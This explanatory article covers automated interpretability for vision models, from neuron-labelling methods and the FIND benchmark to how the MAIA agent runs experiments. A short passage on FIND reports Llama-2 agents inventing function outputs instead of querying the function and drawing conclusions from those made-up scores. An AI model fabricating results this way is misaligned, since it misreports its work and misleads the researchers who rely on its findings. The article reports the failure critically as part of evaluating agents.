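# Multimodal interpretability agents for vision models: MAIA, its predecessors and its successors

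## Units in vision models and the one-shot methods that label them

A multimodal interpretability agent is an AI system that runs experiments on another AI system to explain it. The agent is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. The subject model, the system being studied, is a neural network that works on images, such as one that sorts photographs into classes. The agent feeds the subject model pictures, measures how strongly one part of it responds, proposes what that part detects, and makes new pictures to test the proposal. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) described MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. It was, to their knowledge, the first multimodal agent with tools for interpreting neural networks.

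Since 2017, researchers have written programs that attach a short text label to individual parts of a vision model, a job that agents later took over. Most of these programs produce one-shot descriptions, meaning that they write a label from a fixed set of images and responses without running follow-up experiments. They take little compute, and researchers still compare newer systems against them. But they make errors that more images of the same sort would not fix, which is why researchers built agents.

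### Units, activations and exemplars

An image network passes a picture through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a large set of numbers from those in the layer before. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels. Each channel applies one small pattern detector at every position in the picture and returns a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the pattern appears. To get one number for the whole picture, researchers pool the map, usually by taking its average or maximum. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) note in *LINE* that layers that already return a single number per neuron need no pooling.

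A unit is one neuron, channel or output of a vision model whose response to an image can be reduced to a single number, called its activation. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 output units, one for each named class. Nobody assigns roles to the internal units, but many develop recognisable ones during training. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit that responds to table lamps in a network trained to name places, and one that responds to bicycle wheels in an object classifier.

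Researchers usually find out what a unit responds to by running a large image collection through the network and selecting the images that activate the unit most, called its exemplars. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) keeps 15 exemplars per unit and masks each one so that only regions with activations above the unit's own 99th percentile remain visible. For one unit in a scene classifier, the visible regions were patches of grass near animals, and grass without animals nearby did not activate it.

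Many units don't respond to a single clear concept. Polysemantic units respond to two or more unrelated concepts. For example, the exemplars for one unit that Hernandez and colleagues examined include both dog faces and cupcakes. Other units have no evident theme. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) estimated from the match scores of their labelling method, *CLIP-Dissect*, that between 20 and 30 per cent of the units in two standard classifiers have no simple explanation.

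Bau and colleagues tested whether random mixtures of units look as meaningful as individual units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotated layer keeps all the information, and a network that undoes the rotation in its next step classifies exactly as well. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. So training tends to line concepts up with single units, at least in that network. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), draws the same conclusion. Polysemantic units show that many concepts still do not get a unit of their own.

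Text labels are useful partly because networks have so many units. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has 2,048, and looking through the exemplars of all of them would be tedious. With labels, a researcher can search the units by keyword instead. Hernandez and colleagues studied networks trained on a version of ImageNet in which every face had been blurred for privacy. They searched the labels for words such as "face" and "eyes", checked the hits by hand, and found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on unblurred photographs. Blurring had evidently left enough information for the networks to learn to detect faces, and several of the 142 units appeared to respond mostly to female faces or to Asian faces.

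Labels can also help researchers repair a model. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a classifier on images from ten classes, with the class name printed in the top-left corner of half the images. The printed word was a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test images with randomly chosen words in the corner, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without added words. A search for labels containing "text", "word" or "letter" found 300 of the 1,024 units, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the images with random words by 4.9 percentage points. Part of that gain came from using those test images to decide how many units to delete; without them, the gain was 3.1 points.

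### From a fixed vocabulary to free text

Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues, finds which concept each unit's activations outline best. It needs a dataset in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel, so the team combined several existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the values in its activation maps exceed, over all positions in all images. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image, keeps the area above the threshold as a mask, and compares that mask with the marked region for every concept.

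The score for a unit and a concept is intersection over union, the number of pixels that lie in both regions divided by the number that lie in at least one. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, the region marked "dog" covers 150, and they share 60. The union is 100 + 150 − 60 = 190 pixels, and the score is 60/190, or about 0.32. The real calculation adds up intersections and unions over the whole dataset before dividing. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, the one with the highest score becomes the label. This threshold is low enough that two regions of the same sizes would pass with an overlap of only ten pixels (10/240 is just under 0.042). Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many detectors they count but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This supports using the method to compare networks,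 but gives less reason to trust any particular label.

The vocabulary is the more serious limit. A unit that responds to something absent from Broden scores badly or, worse, gets the nearest available label. Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the labels of units that people found interpretable. The raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet but only 37 per cent in the first, where Broden had too few colours and textures. For labels written by people, the figures were 91 per cent in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first.

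MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), built by Hernandez and colleagues, writes a caption for each unit instead of choosing a label from a fixed vocabulary. An ordinary captioning model would be a poor choice here because it describes one whole scene at a time, while MILAN's captions have to describe what 15 image regions have in common. The team therefore collected its own training data, MILANNOTATIONS. For each of some 20,000 units from seven vision models, including image classifiers and image generators, they showed the unit's exemplar regions to three people and asked what the regions shared. This produced about 60,000 descriptions.

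A model trained on such data drifts towards safe phrases, since "animals" or "objects" is rarely wrong. MILAN counters this by choosing the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of exemplar regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person shown those regions would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any unit at all. The second term is the penalty on generic captions. To see it at work, take some invented numbers. Say "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given the exemplars and 0.05 overall, while "grass near animals" has 0.08 and 0.0005. On the first term alone the vaguer phrase wins. With λ at 0.2, the value the team used, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.01, so the specific phrase wins. A λ of 1 would give the textbook quantity, pointwise mutual information, but it also punishes common words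 like "the" so heavily that the output stops reading as English. For the same reason MILAN applies the formula only to a shortlist of captions that already fit the exemplars well.

MILAN's mistakes tend to involve content that its training data doesn't cover. It labelled a unit whose exemplars included brass instruments "noodle dishes", and its label for the unit with dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark paper, identifies the dependence on a hand-collected dataset as the method's main restriction. Critics disagree about the remaining errors, though each could be right about different units. Oikarinen and Weng find the captions often too generic despite the penalty, whereas Zaigrajew and colleagues find them too narrow to capture broad concepts.

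In MILAN's training data, MILANNOTATIONS, the three people who described a unit often wrote quite different things. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, tried to use these descriptions as an answer key, scoring several methods by how close their labels came to them. They limited the test to 103 units on which at least two of the three annotators roughly agreed, but labelling every unit "depictions" still beat all the methods on average, including MILAN. This happened because a nearly meaningless word is about equally close to all the descriptions of a unit. Hernandez and colleagues had already called their descriptions partial and potentially noisy, so the result is more a reason to distrust the dataset as a benchmark than a refutation of MILAN.

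CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, avoids human labelling by using CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. The program uses CLIP to score every image in a collection against every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's activation on the same images and picks the word whose scores best match the activations. The matching function that worked best is related to MILAN's formula. It gives the top image a weight of 0.998, lowers the weight to 0.97 by the hundredth image, and ignores the rest. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took just under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. The method can also name things that are missing from the images. With a collection that contains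 no dogs, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed outputs. Its limitations are that labels are usually single words and that it ignores where in the picture the activation occurred.

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which looks for the concept that a unit would recognise best if used as a classifier. It scores each concept by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The concepts can be formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, and the program needs image-level labels but no pixel masks. It also includes a significance test, so users can reject labels that chance could explain. Users have to choose between precision and breadth. For one unit in ResNet-18, the best three-term formula was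 "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96, but it covered only 0.3 per cent of the images. Requiring a broader concept gave "recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup", which covered 0.7 per cent and had an AUC of 0.92.

Describe-and-Dissect, from Bai and colleagues, came out in 2024, a month before MAIA, and chains general-purpose models together. It takes a unit's exemplars, adds crops of the regions with the highest activation, and has BLIP, a captioning model, describe each picture. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then condenses the captions into five candidate labels. The last step goes beyond the other methods by running a small experiment. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws ten new pictures for each candidate, and the program measures the unit's activation on all fifty. The candidate whose pictures rank highest becomes the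 label, with some allowance for how closely they resemble the original exemplars. Adding this step improved human ratings only modestly, from 3.84 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. If all five candidates are wrong, the program still chooses the best of them, because it has no way to go back and propose another.

### What the exemplars leave out

Nearly all of these labels are based on the images that activate a unit most strongly. Fifteen exemplars, for instance, are 0.03 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set. Oikarinen and Weng took the units that were easiest to interpret in two networks and sampled images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent well, but in the wider bands the images began to show quite different things, only loosely related to the label. Colour labels still fitted these images better than object labels did.

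They point out that part of this is an artefact of the collection running out of suitable images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of matching images after the top 0.1 per cent. They also acknowledge that some units do different things at different levels of activation, which a label based on the top images cannot show. Bai and colleagues wrote that they knew of no good solution. INVERT is a partial exception because the AUC compares activations across every labelled image, but it is still limited to the images and labels it is given.

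The same unit can have two different sets of exemplars, depending on how its activation map is pooled. Average pooling favours images in which the pattern fills the frame, while max pooling favours images with one strong patch. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that papers make this choice with little or no justification, and they advise caution about comparisons between methods, including their own.

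Even perfectly chosen exemplars may share a feature other than the one that drives the unit's response. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" that probably responds to blue; human annotators made the second mistake too. On ordinary ImageNet images, INVERT's best label for one unit of ResNet-18 was "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added 100 images watermarked with random text, half in Chinese characters and half in Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This unit is one of the three that weigh most in the network's decision that an image shows a carton. An auditor with only the original labels would have missed the unit's response to Chinese text. The team found it because they already suspected watermarks and knew what to add.

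A correlational description of a unit names what tends to be in the picture when the unit's activation is high, while a causal description names what one would have to change in the picture to change the activation. "Zebra" may be a good correlational label for a stripe unit, because zebras and stripes appear together in photographs. Only a picture that separates them, such as one of a striped sofa or of a zebra with its stripes painted out, can show which one the unit responds to. Describe-and-Dissect partly addresses this by testing labels on generated images, but a generated zebra also has stripes, so the test helps only if "stripes" is already among the five candidate labels.

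The early evidence that such errors are common came from language models. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for some 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 saw the passages on which a neuron was most active and wrote a short phrase to explain it (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). A second copy used the phrase to predict the neuron's activations, and the correlation with the true activations became the explanation's score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these explanations on fresh text, all from the best 0.6 per cent and with scores of at least 0.8. The neuron was active in 64 per cent of cases where a sentence contained something that fitted the explanation, and the explanation covered 50 per cent of the cases where the neuron was active. The original scores did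 not predict which explanations would do well in this test (the correlation was −0.1).

Their account of how a bad explanation can score well applies well beyond text. The scoring used ten passages per neuron, five from the top of its range and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is explained as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", so the explanation is wrong about half of what it covers. The top five passages all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. The scoring would detect the error only if "2001" appeared among the random five, and if one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about half a per cent.

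Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test, but theirs tested whether neurons affect how the model uses the concept in their label. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they take for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. In most of the tasks, swapping the neurons picked out by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. The exception was neurons labelled as responding to numbers, but even those had much less effect than neurons chosen because their activation tracked the relevant words. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, and suspected that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain.

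It is uncertain how far this carries over to vision, because the subject was a small language model, the explainer is long superseded, and Hernandez and colleagues changed an image classifier's behaviour by deleting a handful of labelled units. The argument about sampling still holds, because it depends on which inputs the labeller sees and so applies to any labeller, however capable. Rott Shaham and colleagues cite Huang's results to support their view that one-shot labels are useful almost exclusively for generating hypotheses. A hypothesis like "zebra" could then be tested with a picture of a striped sofa, which MAIA has the tools to make.

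## FIND: a text-only agent tested on functions with known answers

About seven months before MAIA, much of the same team presented an agent that ran experiments using text alone. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced this "automated interpretability agent" in *FIND* (2023). It is an ordinary language model that can call a black-box function on inputs of its choice and read the outputs, but never sees the code. It tries some inputs, guesses a rule, tests the guess on more inputs, and stops once it has written a description.

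Nobody knows the right description of a unit in a real network, so it is hard to tell how good such an agent is. The team therefore wrote 2,275 functions with known answers and released them as a benchmark called FIND (function interpretation and description).

### What the benchmark contains

A thousand of the functions take one number and return another. Most are a single standard function, such as a sine or a square root, with randomly chosen parameters, and 15 per cent add or multiply two simpler ones. To imitate the messiness of real networks, the team added random noise to the outputs of 15 per cent of the functions and replaced another 15 per cent with small neural networks trained to approximate them. They also gave 15 per cent an irregular region, where the function returns values close to its overall average instead of following its usual rule. When this region is a bounded interval,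 it is 5 to 20 wide, and the agent may test any input from −128 to 128.

Another thousand functions edit strings of letters. One moves the last letter forward in the alphabet, so that "abc" becomes "abd". About 70 per cent apply two edits in sequence. For example, reversing "apple" and then replacing "a" with "b" gives "elppb".

The remaining 275, which the team calls synthetic neural modules, are the closest to units in a network. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, produces their outputs by following a hidden instruction. In 140 of them, the instruction is to answer 1 if a word relates to a certain concept, such as road transport, and 0 if it doesn't. The function returns

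s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two answers. The agent therefore sees a number between 0 and 1 that behaves much like an activation. A further 60 respond to either of two concepts, like polysemantic units. The last 75 apply a factual rule, such as giving the capital of a country. There are 25 rules, each in one intact version and two versions that return "undefined" for part of the inputs, such as all countries in South America.

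The known answers for the concept functions are slightly uncertain, because Vicuna's scores determine which words count as related. Words that people had associated with a concept scored 0.85 on average, and words taken from other concepts scored 0.08. But words associated with hiking averaged only 0.38 on the hiking function, and unrelated words scored 0.71 on the function for a very abstract concept, "the relationship of an element to its class". An agent that accurately described how those two functions behave might not match the official answer.

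### Two runs with GPT-4

In one published run, the hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4, the strongest backbone the team tried, began with six everyday words. "Car" returned 0.98, while "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree" and "house" all returned less than 0.002. The second query combined four words for emotions, which returned almost nothing, with "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). This suggested transport of some kind, so the third query included "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004). The last query compared "motorcycle" (0.95) and "scooter" (0.54) with a helicopter, a submarine and a spaceship, which all scored close to zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

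That is a good answer after 25 words, and the later queries did test it, since a high score for "boat" or "helicopter" would have ruled it out. But it is slightly off, because trains are also ground transport, and the low score for "train" suggested that the function has to do with roads. GPT-4 also never tried a word like "motorway", so it had no evidence that the function responds only to vehicles.

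A run on a numeric function went less well. The function was

f(x) = −4.5 tanh(2π(x − 5.7)/5.9) + 5.2

which is a smooth step that stays at 9.7, falls steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tested the ends of the range and zero, then a few points in between, and then every whole number from −50 to 50. This was a sensible way to find the step, and the outputs showed it clearly: 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8. Yet GPT-4 wrote that the fall happens between −6 and 0, and it reported noise that the function does not have. The code it submitted returns 0.7 at zero, where its own first query had returned 9.7. More sampling would not have helped, because GPT-4 already had the right numbers and misread them.

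### How the team scored the answers

For numeric functions, the agent has to submit code as well as a description. The benchmark compares the agent's function g with the true function f over the whole range:

error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

where E stands for the average over x. An error below 0.1 counts as a success. In the run above, the error works out at about 0.04, so GPT-4's misplaced step passes. The two functions differ noticeably at only about a dozen of the 257 whole numbers in the range, and an average over the range barely registers that. An irregular region 5 to 20 wide covers between 2 and 8 per cent of the range, so code that ignores it can often pass as well. String functions have a stricter test, in which the code has to reproduce the true outputs exactly on ten test inputs.

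A version of Vicuna fine-tuned for the task judges the agent's written descriptions of string functions and synthetic modules. It reads a description and three examples, only one of which comes from the function described, and picks the one that fits. For "maps countries to capitals", the examples might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, and ruby and red. The judge repeats this for ten sets of three. Guessing would give a score of 0.33.

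Given the true descriptions, the judge picked correctly at least 95 per cent of the time in every category, slightly more often than GPT-4 did. The team had fine-tuned the judge on true descriptions of these same functions, however, which makes this result weaker evidence of its reliability. The judge's agreement with human raters is more reassuring, with rank correlations of about 0.9 between their scores on a sample of descriptions written by GPT-4.

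However, the test penalizes descriptions only slightly for missing exceptions. When a rule has a gap, only two of the ten sets come from the gap, so a description that misses it entirely can still score 0.8. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge this and found that descriptions of functions with gaps scored slightly higher than those of intact functions.

### What the agents found and missed

GPT-4 was clearly the best backbone, but it was far from reliable. Its code succeeded on 33 per cent of the numeric functions and 23 per cent of the string functions, compared with 12 and 13 per cent for GPT-3.5. Its descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82 even though its code rarely reproduced them, which shows how lenient the description test is. By the team's own count, the best agent failed to adequately describe 48 per cent of the functions.

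The two Llama-2 models, open models from Meta, barely functioned as agents. Their code almost never worked, and their string descriptions scored no better than guessing. They often made up the function's outputs instead of calling it. In one run, where the concept was journalism, Llama-2 made up scores for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" and concluded that the function responds to physical objects. On average, GPT-4 exchanged 4.1 messages with a function, GPT-3.5 exchanged 2.1 and the Llama-2 models exchanged 1.4.

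GPT-4 was good at describing a function's overall structure but poor at finding exceptions. It almost never found the gaps in the factual rules, even though it had been told that there might be some and asked to describe them. Rott Shaham blamed insufficient sampling in an interview for Gordon's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (2024), an MIT news article. Simple arithmetic supports this. About one country in sixteen is in South America, so an agent that tried five countries at random would miss a gap there nearly three times in four. Huang and colleagues found the same sampling problem in explanations of GPT-2's neurons. An agent can choose its own inputs, but this helps only if it tests some that fall in the gap. The team note that in a real network such a gap could come from bias in the training data, which an auditor would want to find.

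### Starting from exemplars

For comparison, the team also gave the same language models ten inputs per function, with the outputs, and asked for a description without further experiments. They call this setting MILAN because that method also works from fixed examples, but they didn't use the MILAN captioner itself. In a third setting, the agent started from the ten inputs and could then run its own experiments. The table gives the description scores for the synthetic modules.

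| Task and setting | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, agent alone | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Concepts, one-shot | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Concepts, agent with exemplars | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Facts, agent alone | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Facts, one-shot | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Facts, agent with exemplars | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

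In the table, an agent working alone doesn't consistently outperform non-interactive methods, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction. On concepts, the one-shot method did better with every backbone, by 0.33 with GPT-4. On facts, the agent alone did better with three of the four backbones, but never by more than 0.04.

This comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage, because people who knew the answer chose the ten inputs, and two of them were always related to the function. Only the agent had to find a related word itself. It tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. With real units, exemplars offer a similar head start, and researchers can find them without knowing the answer.

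Once the agent had the ten inputs, further experiments raised GPT-4's score on facts from 0.74 to 0.92 but left its score on concepts at 0.89. A plausible reason is that two related words are often enough to identify a concept, whereas two examples of a rule fit many rules. Germany and Berlin, for example, fit both "capital of the country" and "largest city in the country", and the agent needs another query, such as Australia, to tell the two rules apart.

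Later work also gives mixed evidence on whether experiments help. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. It stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, but kept improving when it could choose its own queries. It did worse when it was given the queries and answers from those runs as plain data, so some of the benefit came from the process of testing ideas, although the data also left out the written analysis that had accompanied each query. The result is compatible with FIND's, since inputs a model chooses itself can be more useful than random examples but less useful than well-chosen ones.

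Agents built on stronger models do not always beat one-shot methods either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain components of language models that researchers had already studied. The agent matched the published explanations about as well as Claude did when it only read a fixed batch of experimental results. But the published explanations were an unreliable standard. One of them said that a component attends to the previous word, but the component attended most strongly to that word in only 42 per cent of fresh examples. Claude also appeared to have memorised at least one of the published findings. Neither problem arises with functions that researchers build themselves, which is a good argument for benchmarks like FIND.

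### From words to images

Every input in FIND is a number, a word or a string. To study an image unit, an agent has to look at the exemplars and notice what they share, such as stripes. A text-only model could in principle send prompts to an image generator and read the activations, but it could not check whether the images matched the prompts or see which part of an image the unit responded to. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that working only through language limited the earlier agent. They gave MAIA a backbone that processes images directly, because its experiments return images as well as numbers.

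MAIA kept much of the older design, including treating a unit as a black box and working in repeated rounds. Schwettmann and colleagues had suggested that finding exemplars could be one of an agent's tools, and it is often the first tool that MAIA uses. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a MAIA-style agent is still prompted to run small experiments on a neuron that it can only call, then give a description in a set format. The 2023 agent was already iterative in the road transport run, which took four rounds of queries, each based on the results of the one before. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) therefore undersell it in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* when they describe it as making a single pass over the inputs and credit MAIA with adding iteration.

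Later teams also followed FIND in testing agents on systems with known answers. MAIA's developers built synthetic vision neurons, and Li and colleagues built 130 image recognition models with deliberate flaws. Schwettmann and colleagues had warned that success on such systems is necessary but not sufficient, because the real test is whether an agent can produce useful findings about trained networks.

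## How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA combines GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can take in images, with a library of Python functions for experimenting on vision models. At the start of each run, GPT-4V receives the documentation for these functions and a task, such as describing what activates unit 122 in layer 4 of ResNet-152, an image classifier. GPT-4V replies with a short Python program. The surrounding software runs it and returns the resulting images and numbers. GPT-4V then revises its list of hypotheses and writes another program, repeating this cycle until it is confident enough to give a description and a short label.

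Because MAIA writes programs, it can combine several functions in one experiment. One example in the documentation generates a picture of a dog standing on grass, makes a second version with a cat instead of the dog, measures the unit's activation on both, gets text descriptions of both, and saves the results. Tools are also easy to add, since each is just another function. To give MAIA a different job, such as looking for biases in a classifier, Rott Shaham and colleagues needed to change little more than the task text.

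The drawback is that the backbone has to write code that runs. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reran MAIA on two vision models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the open models they tried as backbones couldn't do this. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, could, but its first run left about 10 neurons in one vision model and 20 in the other without descriptions. The runs cost about $65 and $116 per 100 neurons. At those prices, labelling the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,400, while CLIP-Dissect needs only minutes. *AnyBottle* describes MAIA as impractical for a dictionary of thousands of learned concepts, but affordable when only a handful need names.

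### The routine in the prompt

The task prompt sets out what MAIA should do in each round. After seeing the latest results, MAIA should summarise what the activating images have in common, leaving out earlier hypotheses. It should then write down several hypotheses, some broad and some very specific. Some may combine unrelated concepts, in case the unit is polysemantic. The next program has to test every hypothesis on the list, and MAIA can repeat an experiment if the result was unclear. It should answer only after more than one experiment has confirmed its hypothesis.

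MAIA's answer consists of a longer description and a label of a few words, such as "wheels on cars". If the unit responds to several concepts, the description lists them all, separated by "OR". The team instructs MAIA to make descriptions complete and very specific, preferring "dogs running on the grass" to "dog". This instruction serves a similar purpose to MILAN's penalty on generic captions. It may also encourage overly narrow descriptions, which MAIA sometimes produces.

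### Measuring a unit

MAIA queries the subject model through a part of the library called System. MAIA specifies a model, a layer and a unit number, and passes in a list of images. For each image, System returns the unit's activation and a copy of the image, darkened except for the regions that activate the unit most. The activation is the maximum over the unit's activation map, so a single region that strongly activates the unit is enough to produce a high value.

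The masked copy helps MAIA distinguish between things that appear in the same image. If a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the activation alone cannot show which one the unit responds to, but the mask may hide everything except the grass. This evidence is not conclusive, since an agent that relied on the mask alone would have left the animals out of its label for Hernandez and colleagues' grass-near-animals unit.

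MAIA treats a unit as a black box, so it can use the same function on a convolutional channel, a neuron in another type of network, or a classifier's output for a single class. But MAIA can only read activations, not change them. By changing the picture, it can get causal evidence about what the unit detects, but not about how the unit affects the rest of the model. Atkinson and Feucht argue that researchers should test explanations by intervening on the unit itself, because correctly predicting its activations is not enough.

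### Tools for making and reading images

One function returns the unit's exemplars, here the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate it most, along with their activations and the masked copies. Rott Shaham and colleagues' released code has users download precomputed exemplars for the standard models, so MAIA does not have to run the whole image collection through the network each time. The exemplars give MAIA a starting point that the agent in FIND lacked when it worked alone.

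The exemplars also provide a baseline for later experiments. If MAIA thinks a unit responds to tennis balls, and its generated images of tennis balls activate the unit about as strongly as the exemplars do, that is reasonable evidence for the hypothesis. If they activate it much less, either the hypothesis is missing something or the generated images are poor.

MAIA makes new images by writing prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produces one image per prompt. This lets MAIA separate things that usually appear together in photographs, such as stripes and zebras, and vary one element at a time. An example in the documentation starts with a fox and a rabbit watching a movie under a starry sky, then replaces the rabbit with a bear, and then the night sky with a sunrise. If the activation drops only when the rabbit is replaced, the rabbit probably contributed to it.

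The conclusion is only probable because the three pictures are generated separately. The fox may be larger or the colours warmer in one of them, and with only one picture per prompt, these chance differences can be mistaken for effects of changing the prompt. MAIA can repeat a prompt to average them out, but the interface doesn't require it to.

When it works, the editing tool reduces this problem by changing one thing in a picture and leaving the rest alone. It uses InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits an image according to a written instruction, and returns each original next to its edited version. In one experiment, MAIA put antelope horns on a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in any photograph. In the published interface, however, the tool generates a picture from a text prompt and then edits that picture, so MAIA cannot use it to change a suspected detail in one of the exemplars.

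Two more functions describe images in text. One describes the highlighted region in each image, and the other summarises what a group of images have in common. Both pass the images to a new instance of GPT-4V with no access to the earlier experiments. The team added them to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read results as support for what one already believes. An agent looking for bow ties may mistake a blurry patch of collar for one, and a new instance is less likely to do so because it isn't looking for them. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA used these functions when its earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated.

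This resembles blinding in a medical trial, where the person who assesses the patients does not know who received the drug. But the fresh instance sees only the images that MAIA chose to make. If they all show bow ties, even an unbiased observer can report only bow ties, and the experiment does not test how the unit responds to scarves.

The last function is a log, where MAIA records the activations, images and descriptions at the end of each experiment. The software includes these records in later prompts. MAIA decides what to record, and anything it leaves out is unavailable in later rounds. The team suggests keeping data that clearly supports or refutes a hypothesis. This keeps the prompts short, but MAIA could easily omit weak or puzzling results that might have been informative together. The log also adds a reminder to continue experimenting if the new images' activations are below a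 threshold taken from the exemplars.

### A unit that responds to bow ties

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from the team's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes part of a run on a single neuron. The exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. A one-shot method would have had to choose a label from these photographs alone, although they fit several. MAIA listed three possible causes (facial expressions, chins and neckties) and designed experiments to test each.

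In one experiment, MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a human face, and the neuron's activation rose. If the neuron responded only to facial expressions or only to chins, the bow tie should have made little difference, so the result counts against both hypotheses and suggests that the neuron responds to something worn at the neck.

The experiment cannot show whether the neuron responds to bow ties in general or only to those with a face above them. To find out, MAIA would need to test bow ties in other settings, and the published examples include one on a child and another on a pet. The experiment also cannot show whether the neuron prefers bow ties to ordinary neckties. To test that, MAIA would have to put a long tie on the same person and compare the two activations.

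If MAIA replaces a bow tie with a plain shirt and the activation falls, the neuron's response depended on the bow tie in that picture, whereas a rise after adding a bow tie shows only that a bow tie helps. A neuron that responded to either bow ties or pearl necklaces would respond more when MAIA added a bow tie, but its activation would not fall much if MAIA replaced the bow tie with pearls.

The published runs are excerpts, and MAIA often runs many more experiments before it reaches a conclusion. Full logs are in an online experiment browser, and the released code saves the results of each batch of runs as a web page. A person can therefore check which experiments led to a label, which is impossible with MILAN's labels.

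### Images that do not match the instructions

These experiments depend on image tools that often fail to follow MAIA's instructions. InstructPix2Pix may leave an object in place when told to remove it, remove the wrong object, or change far too much or too little of the picture. It also has trouble with instructions that refer to the relative positions of objects, and with unusual changes such as replacing a person with a vase. The trouble with unusual changes is a problem because MAIA needs the editor most for unusual pictures, since it can already find ordinary ones among the exemplars.

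The team's remedy is to have MAIA ask for replacements instead of removals. For example, "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" works better than "remove the bowtie". Some edits still fail. A replacement also adds something new to the image, so a change in activation may be due to the new shirt rather than the missing bowtie. MAIA could check this by trying several replacements.

Stable Diffusion has similar weaknesses. It handles negative prompts badly, so a request for a flagpole without a flag may well produce a flag. It sometimes adds or omits objects and tends to attach attributes to the wrong part of the picture. Suppose MAIA is testing the hypothesis that a unit responds to red balls, and it requests a red ball on a blue table. If it gets a blue ball on a red table, the activation will be low, and MAIA may drop a correct hypothesis. Rott Shaham and colleagues confirm that such errors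 sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong answer.

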